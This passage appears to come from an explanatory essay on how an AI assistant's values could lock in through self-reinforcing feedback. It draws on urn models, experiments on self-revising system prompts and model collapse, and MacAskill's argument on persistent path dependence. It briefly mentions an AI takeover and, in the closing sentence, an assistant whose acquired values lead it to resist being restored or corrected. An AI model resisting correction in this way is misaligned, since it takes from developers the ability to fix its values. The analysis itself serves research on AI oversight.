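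A single share can't represent both the loss of words and the change in how common the top word is. Suppose a language has ten words, one of which makes up half of all text while the others share the rest equally. If five words disappear and the remaining five become equally common, the vocabulary has halved, but the most common word's share has fallen from 50 to 20 per cent. In an urn with two colours, one colour can disappear only if the other takes over completely.

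A Pólya urn with a colour for every word would still not fit the GPT-2 results. Each word's expected share would stay the same while its actual share varied more and more between runs, so the average square of each share could not fall. The sum of these squares is the chance that two random words match, so that chance could not fall on average either. In GPT-2 it fell substantially, which means that something besides fair reinforcement was moving probability away from common words. Srivastava does not isolate the cause. Training on human text can produce the same combination of changes, so the combination alone does not show that a model has been reinforcing its own output.

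A model's text can become less repetitive within short passages while its overall vocabulary shrinks, so measuring only short passages can hide the loss. Liu found that the proportion of distinct words in each 100-word passage rose from 89 to 98 per cent in GPT-2, and Srivastava's runs showed a similar rise. But when Srivastava compared much longer texts of equal length, the number of distinct words had fallen by 43 per cent.

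Srivastava's reruns agreed well on the direction of these changes. The direction depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words when it generates training text. At a temperature of 0.7, every measure of diversity fell, and at 1.25 every measure rose. As the temperature increased between these values, the most common word began to lose dominance at about 0.93, and the number of distinct words began to grow at about 1.04. Every individual run that allowed a full comparison showed the same order, and five new runs confirmed this order.

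A developer who knew the temperature could therefore forecast whether vocabulary would shrink, at least over nine generations of this model. Forecasting which words would disappear is much harder, because two runs could each lose a quarter of their vocabulary but lose different words. Similarly, an observer who counted how many values an assistant retained, without checking which ones, could miss that two runs had kept different values.

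### Models that rewrite their own instructions

The training experiments changed models' weights but measured solutions, answers and words. Experiments on self-revision study values more directly, but they do not change the weights. No experiment of either kind has tracked how the values in a capable system's weights change over a long period.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model had nine runs, three in each condition, for a total of 54. Stroganov used keywords to identify the values in the resulting prompts and measured how much they overlapped. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the average was 0.587 between runs of the same model and 0.476 between different models.

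Reruns of one model produced sets of values that were not identical but were somewhat more alike than those from different models. Most of the overlap did not depend on which model wrote the prompts. This fits the earlier finding that the same few values were common in all six models from the first prompt onwards. An observer could have forecast these values before the revisions began, and knowing the model would have improved the forecast only modestly.

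The remaining disagreement is hard to interpret because a keyword measure may count "honesty" in one prompt and "truthfulness" in another as different values, and it ignores how a prompt ranks the values it mentions. The overlap between prompts that a model writes separately, without a chain of revisions, would be a baseline like the Music Lab's independent listeners. If these separate prompts also overlapped by about 0.587, the revisions would have added no path dependence that this measure could detect.

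Both Claude models declared in every run that their prompts had converged, while GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine runs. Even with so few runs, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But a model's declaration is weak evidence that its values have settled, because one model may be more inclined to call a task finished, while another may keep rewording a prompt whose meaning has long been stable. Even if every run of a model stops changing, the runs can stop at different prompts.

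Stroganov's method may also make agreement more likely than it would be if the weights changed. The same network writes every revision, so the inclinations from its original training keep influencing the prompt. If a developer trained the network on each revised prompt, each round of training would change it slightly, and those inclinations could weaken or change.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* measured differences in performance, which are an even less direct measure of values. The threefold narrowing of those differences, mentioned earlier, doesn't necessarily mean that the agents' values converged. An agent that values caution and one that values speed might both learn to test their code before submitting it. Their scores would then be similar even if they still disagreed about when to take a risk.

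To test whether the values converged, researchers would have to compare the revised values directly, give the agents choices in which caution and speed conflict, and repeat the runs from each starting value. If all the runs ended with the same balance between caution and speed, the task would have supplied a common attractor. If runs from one starting value ended with different balances but equal scores, performance would be predictable but the values would not.

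### Loops between models and their users

Models may also reinforce themselves through the people who use them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop in which models learn people's beliefs from text, repeat them to users, and later learn them again from what those users write. They simulated this loop with language-model agents. In records of real conversations with GPT models, they also found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after the release of new versions.

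Such a loop would produce these drops, but they come from a single history. A new version may attract different users or lead existing users to bring different tasks, which could reduce diversity without changing anyone's beliefs. The simulations can be rerun, but their results depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. Stronger evidence would require several separate groups, each using a model that learned only from that group. If the groups started alike and ended with different beliefs, the loop would have made the outcome depend on early events.

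## Forecasting and steering such a process

Whether anyone could forecast an AI system's final values depends on the kind of forecast. An observer might predict only that the values will settle, list where they could settle, give the odds of each outcome, or name the outcome a particular system will reach. Each forecast requires different knowledge, some of which a developer can get by experiment.

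### What each forecast requires

In the earlier example, an assistant resolves conflicts between honesty and kindness by precedent. To predict that honesty's share will settle, an observer has to know how much each new ruling counts compared with the old ones, and whether anything besides the present share affects the next ruling. A long period with little change is weak evidence that the share has settled. A share that moves in steps of constant size can stay near one value for thousands of rulings and then leave, and a slow three-way cycle can look still for as long as anyone watches.

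To list the possible end points, she needs to know the feedback rule at every share, including shares the assistant has never had. If the rule is Pólya's, every share between 0 and 1 is a possible end point, so the list doesn't help her narrow the forecast.

The odds of each outcome also depend on the starting weights and the size of the steps. Suppose honesty can end with 15 or 85 per cent of the rulings. Without knowing how many precedents training supplied on each side, a forecaster can't tell whether the 85 per cent outcome has an even chance or is nearly certain. If she can't measure those starting weights, she can estimate the odds by running the process many times.

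Predicting the actual outcome requires knowing the small events that lead to it. A developer may be able to do this better than Arthur's observer, because she controls some of the events that look like chance to outsiders. If she fixes the order of the training cases and the random numbers that the software uses, she can run the process once in private and know how an exact repeat will end. This doesn't work for events she can't fix in advance, such as what users will write.

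### How many reruns are enough

Suppose an assistant has a second end point that it reaches in 30 per cent of runs. There is a 34 per cent chance (0.7³) that three reruns will all miss it, so a developer who stops after three matching results has learned little about whether other end points exist.

Agreement among more runs is better evidence, but the evidence accumulates slowly. If the other end points have a combined probability of *q*, the chance that *n* runs all reach the main one is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest *q* consistent with such agreement at 95 per cent confidence.

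| Runs that all agree | Largest combined probability of other outcomes not ruled out | Chance of missing an outcome with probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | less than 0.0001% |

The experiment on self-written system prompts had nine runs per model. Even if all nine had ended at the same prompt, other outcomes could still have had a combined probability of 28 per cent.

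When the runs disagree, the developer also wants to know how many end points she hasn't seen. A rule from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good gives a rough guide. The chance that the next run ends somewhere new is about the number of end points seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If eight end points came up only once in twenty runs, that chance is about 40 per cent. An assistant with separate precedents on twenty subjects would keep producing new combinations for more runs than the developer could afford.

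Each run also has to last long enough to converge. Van de Rijt had enough participants for this, so he could show that the more appealing option won every trial. Had he stopped early, the less appealing option would have seemed to win some trials.

### One model, the next model and the deployed one

Reruns that start from one trained model show how chance affects that model after training, but not how chance affected the training itself. If half the models that a training recipe produces always came to favour honesty and the other half always came to favour kindness, 59 reruns of one model would all agree, but the next model trained with that recipe would still be equally likely to favour either value.

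Franchini gives a mathematical version of this problem. Each urn has a rule π(*x*) = *a* + *bx*, with *a* and *b* drawn at random once and then fixed. Its share settles at *a*/(1 − *b*) in every rerun. In his example, the final shares of different urns have a standard deviation of about 0.24, not far below the 0.29 of a 1+1 Pólya urn, but rerunning a single urn would reveal none of this variation.

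Real training runs vary with the random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeating one training recipe with a different seed, which changed the order of the data and some of the initial weights. The variation from training was roughly twice the usual error bar for a benchmark of the size used, which is 3.4 percentage points either way and covers only the choice of test questions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), models fine-tuned on the same data with three seeds had moderately different scores on tests of cognitive bias, but averaging over the seeds revealed a consistent pattern.

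Larger models may vary less between training runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word predictions of models that differed only in their seeds. The larger models grew more alike again late in training, while the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. The study did not measure values, but if values follow the same pattern, two models from one recipe might treat ordinary requests alike and still differ over rare conflicts.

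To forecast the next model, a developer has to repeat the training as well as rerun the model. With a fixed budget, training several models and rerunning each a few times may be better than rerunning one model 59 times.

After release, the assistant has only one history. The developer estimated the odds from reruns with simulated users or old conversations, and nobody knows how closely those resemble real use. How useful the odds are depends on how the assistant is deployed. If a million users each have a copy with its own private memory, and each copy has an independent 30 per cent chance of reaching the second end point, about 300,000 copies will reach it. Nobody can predict which ones, but the developer can plan for the number. If all the users share one assistant with one memory, there is a 30 per cent chance that it reaches the second end point for everyone.

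### Measuring the response curve

A developer can avoid many of these reruns by measuring the feedback rule directly. She could write a memory file in which 60 of 100 rulings favour honesty, present a new conflict and record the decision. She would restore the file before each further conflict, then repeat the test with files containing 10, 20 or 90 rulings for honesty. Where the decisions favour honesty at a higher rate than the rulings in the file, honesty's share would tend to grow in a real run. Like adding balls to an urn, this test also separates reinforcement from a fixed hidden bias.

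The record of a single run contains some of the same information. Suppose honesty's share rises from 60 to 62 per cent while the number of rulings grows from 1,000 to 1,100. The number of rulings for honesty has then risen from 600 to 682, which is 82 of the last 100, so the response at a share of about 0.61 is roughly 0.82. Franchini gives the general formula and notes that it recovers the curve only at the shares the run has visited. If an assistant's share has always stayed near 0.6, its record provides no evidence about another end point at 0.1.

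Researchers have already measured such curves for language models that respond to one another. In De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, each agent saw a list of the other agents' opinions and chose between two options that it had no reason to rank. Let *m* be the difference between the two camps as a fraction of the group. For nearly all the models, the chance of choosing the first option was close to

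½(1 + tanh(β*m*)),

where β measures the pull of the majority. If β is below 1, an even split is the only equilibrium. If β is above 1, the even split becomes unstable and there are two possible majorities. An observer who measures this one number can therefore tell whether the outcome will be predictable, without rerunning the whole group.

The response must be measured precisely to show which way the share tends to move. Under the majority-of-three rule with *p* = 0.9, a share of 0.6 produces a response of 0.618, a gap of 1.8 percentage points. At 200 queries per setting, the standard error can be as large as 3.5 percentage points, which could hide the direction of movement. Reducing the standard error to half the gap would take about 3,000 queries. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a shortcut that calculates the probability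 of each answer from the model's internal scores for the two possible first words. This removes the sampling error for a given prompt, but not the differences between one conflict and another.

Sometimes a few points on the curve are enough to test for lock-in. Gelastopoulos and colleagues note that their test, which compares the jump at the halfway mark with the difference in appeal, requires data only near an even split. The developer can't use it to predict how large a lasting majority would be.

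*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) is the best test of the whole approach so far. Its agents decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Baumann and Starnini queried the model 200 times for each combination of sharers and accounts followed, then used the results to predict outcomes in networks of 1,000 agents. The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the number of initial sharers at which a post suddenly spread through most of the network.

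But the predictions failed when they were based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared a post. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1 per cent of the time. When it saw 20 of 100 contacts share one, it did the same between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. So a developer can't assume that 6 precedents out of 10 will influence an assistant as much as 600 out of 1,000.

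The influence can also weaken. De Marzo and colleagues found that β falls in large groups for most models. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this to models having trouble detecting a weak majority in a long list, although they correctly identify a strong one in a list of any length. Suppose an assistant's β is 1.2 when it has 50 precedents and 0.9 when it has 500. A developer who measured the curve only at 50 precedents would forecast a lasting majority of 83 per cent, but that majority would slowly disappear as the memory grew.

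Once the developer has a reliable curve, she can simulate thousands of histories on a laptop instead of rerunning the real process many times. But any error in the curve affects every simulated history, so their agreement doesn't show that the curve is right. The method is also harder to apply to values stored in the model's weights, because testing different shares then means training a separate copy of the model for each one, and that training may change more than the share.

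### Steering an outcome that nobody can predict

People can influence a process without being able to forecast it. Adding one red ball to a Pólya urn that holds one red and one white raises the expected long-run share of red from 0.5 to 0.667. The outcome is still unpredictable, since that share has a standard deviation of 0.24, but red is now three times as likely as white to end up with the majority.

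| Starting urn and rule | Extra red balls | Expected final share of red | Chance of a red majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 white, Pólya rule | 1 | 0.667 | 75% |
| 100 red, 100 white, Pólya rule | 1 | 0.5025 | 53% |
| 100 red, 100 white, Pólya rule | 10 | 0.524 | 76% |
| 100 red, 100 white, majority of three with *p* = 0.9 | 10 | about 0.71 | about 79% |

In a Pólya urn with 100 balls of each color, it takes a hundred extra reds to raise the expected share of red as much as one extra red does in an urn with one ball of each color. It makes no difference whether the 200 balls were there at the start or were added by earlier draws, so an intervention of a given size has less effect as the urn fills.

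The last two rows start from the same balls, and red's chance of a majority is about the same in both. But the ten extra balls move red's expected share by 21 points under the majority rule, instead of 2, because that rule amplifies a small lead until red has either 85 or 15 per cent. This feedback makes the outcome hard to predict and an early push more powerful.

Arthur drew practical advice from this in 1983. A government can usually let the better technology emerge by itself when returns are diminishing, and timing matters little. But under increasing returns, the technology that survives may not be the best, and timing is crucial. If the government clearly favours one outcome, Arthur recommends tilting the process towards it at the outset, and thinks this works especially well when the market is already close to locking in that outcome.

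Late intervention is much harder to control. Arthur imagines a government that wants both road and rail to carry freight and subsidises whichever has fallen behind. A small subsidy won't revive it, while a large one will drive out the other. Persistence may sometimes work where a single push fails. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments in which a committed minority of language-model agents overturned a convention the rest had adopted.

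### Acting before anyone knows what is best

A market is easiest to steer early, when people know least about the options. In Arthur's worked example, about two markets in three have locked in after fifteen adoptions. A regulator who needs fifteen adoptions to find out which technology is better will usually find out after the market has locked in.

Arthur considers two ways a government could try to keep competing technologies alive. It could give early adopters of an undeveloped technology a right to compensation from later users, much like a patent. Latecomers will get round a right that covers only a narrow variant, but a right that covers a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, will discourage others from exploring. The government could also pay for the exploration of promising but less popular technologies. But somebody has to judge which ones are promising, and Arthur mentions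 the controversy over solar subsidies as an example of how hard that is.

Delaying lock-in also has a drawback, because under increasing returns people benefit from choosing the same thing. In the worked example, the next R-agent gets 60 points from A if the first hundred adopters all chose it, but only 35 if the regulator kept the market evenly split. This loss grows with every adoption, so keeping options open is sensible only while there is still something important to learn.

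An AI developer has some options that don't exist in a market. She can save a copy of the assistant before it starts to rule on conflicts between honesty and kindness, collect difficult cases without letting the rulings become precedents, and restore the saved copy if the results are bad. She can do this without knowing the right balance in advance, but she has to notice a bad result and still be willing and able to go back.

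### Predictable effects on an unpredictable future

The same distinction matters for people who hope to improve the very long-term future. In an essay for Forethought on persistent path dependence, the philosopher William MacAskill answers the objection that the effects of our actions "wash out" over long enough periods. Those who raise it often make an exception for human extinction, and conclude that preventing extinction matters far more than improving the future in other ways.

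MacAskill accepts that a lasting influence has to meet three conditions. It must be path dependent, so that it could easily have failed to occur. It must last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it must predictably change the expected value of the future.

Meeting the last condition doesn't require predicting the outcome. In the 1+1 urn, adding a red ball meets it for someone who knows that red is better. Swapping the first two random numbers that decide the colours may change the final share just as much, but someone who hasn't seen the numbers can't tell in which direction, so she has no reason to prefer either order. Much of what we do is probably like the swap. For example, delaying an assistant's first conversation by a minute may change its final values completely without making them any better in expectation.

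In urn terms, the claim that effects wash out means that something keeps pulling the process back to a known end point. Under the pure Pólya rule, the extra ball's effect on the expected share stays at 16.7 percentage points forever. With a pull of strength ε = 0.1, the effect falls to about 5 points after a million draws, and with ε = 0.5 it nearly disappears. The objection may therefore hold for only some features of society.

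MacAskill first replies that the objection undermines its own exception. If humans died out, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation, and he puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the cosmos at around 50 per cent. On those figures, preventing extinction mostly changes who lives here, so someone who assumes that all civilisations are equally good on average should value it perhaps 75 per cent less. An AI that took over would also probably build a civilisation, so calling a takeover bad in the long run means judging that one surviving civilisation would be better than another.

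MacAskill's main reply is that past upheaval is a poor guide to the future because its causes may end. Rulers die, they can't fully determine their successors' values, and new technologies and foreign rivals disrupt their plans. Advanced AI could remove each of these limits. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. The first draw from a 1+1 urn also removes a third of the variance, so on his estimate this century would matter about as much as that draw. The figure is a personal judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen.

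He also argues that modest control can become permanent. Leaders who are secure for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of failure falls. If each stage has a 10 per cent chance of failure, the leaders have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages and are certain to fail eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves at each stage, they have an 81 per cent chance of staying in power forever. The time to intervene would then be the first stages, long before control looked permanent.

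### Reaching the wrong target reliably

A developer who dislikes the uncertainty could remove it with a strong, continuing pull towards one balance between honesty and kindness, but she might choose the wrong balance. Franchini discusses a controller that keeps the proportions of different cell types near a target. Systems that differ in the strength of the correction approach the same target at different speeds. If their targets differ, their final proportions differ by just as much, and a stronger correction doesn't reduce that error.

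A slightly mistaken target can be better than none. Suppose the best outcome is for honesty to win 80 per cent of conflicts. A 1+1 Pólya urn misses this by 34 percentage points on average. A strong pull towards 60 per cent is better, because it misses by only 20 points every time. A strong pull towards 20 per cent is worse than no pull, because it misses by 60 points every time, whereas one in five runs with no pull would end within ten points of the best balance.

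Rerunning the process won't reveal a mistake that every run makes. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, simulated people and AI systems learned from one another's beliefs, and all 15 simulations settled on a false belief once mutual trust passed a threshold. *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces* (2025) finds that social influence can lead online ratings to a single, predictable value that misrepresents what people think. If copies of an assistant end up with different values, the developer can at least tell that something other than good reasons decided the outcome, but gets no such warning if a thousand copies share the same mistaken value.

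Finnveden and colleagues see this danger in institutions that could last for millions of years. Such institutions could be an existential risk if their values were poorly chosen and too inflexible, though some stability may also be necessary to preserve humane values or liberal democracy. A pull towards a target that people can revise seems to offer both stability and flexibility, but a revision takes effect slowly if the old rulings still count. If the developer discovers her mistake after a million rulings and changes the target, the assistant needs another three million rulings to close half the gap to the new target, even with a pull as strong as ε = 0.5. She can correct it faster by discarding the old precedents or restoring a saved copy, if she kept one, provided that the values the assistant has acquired don't lead it to resist.
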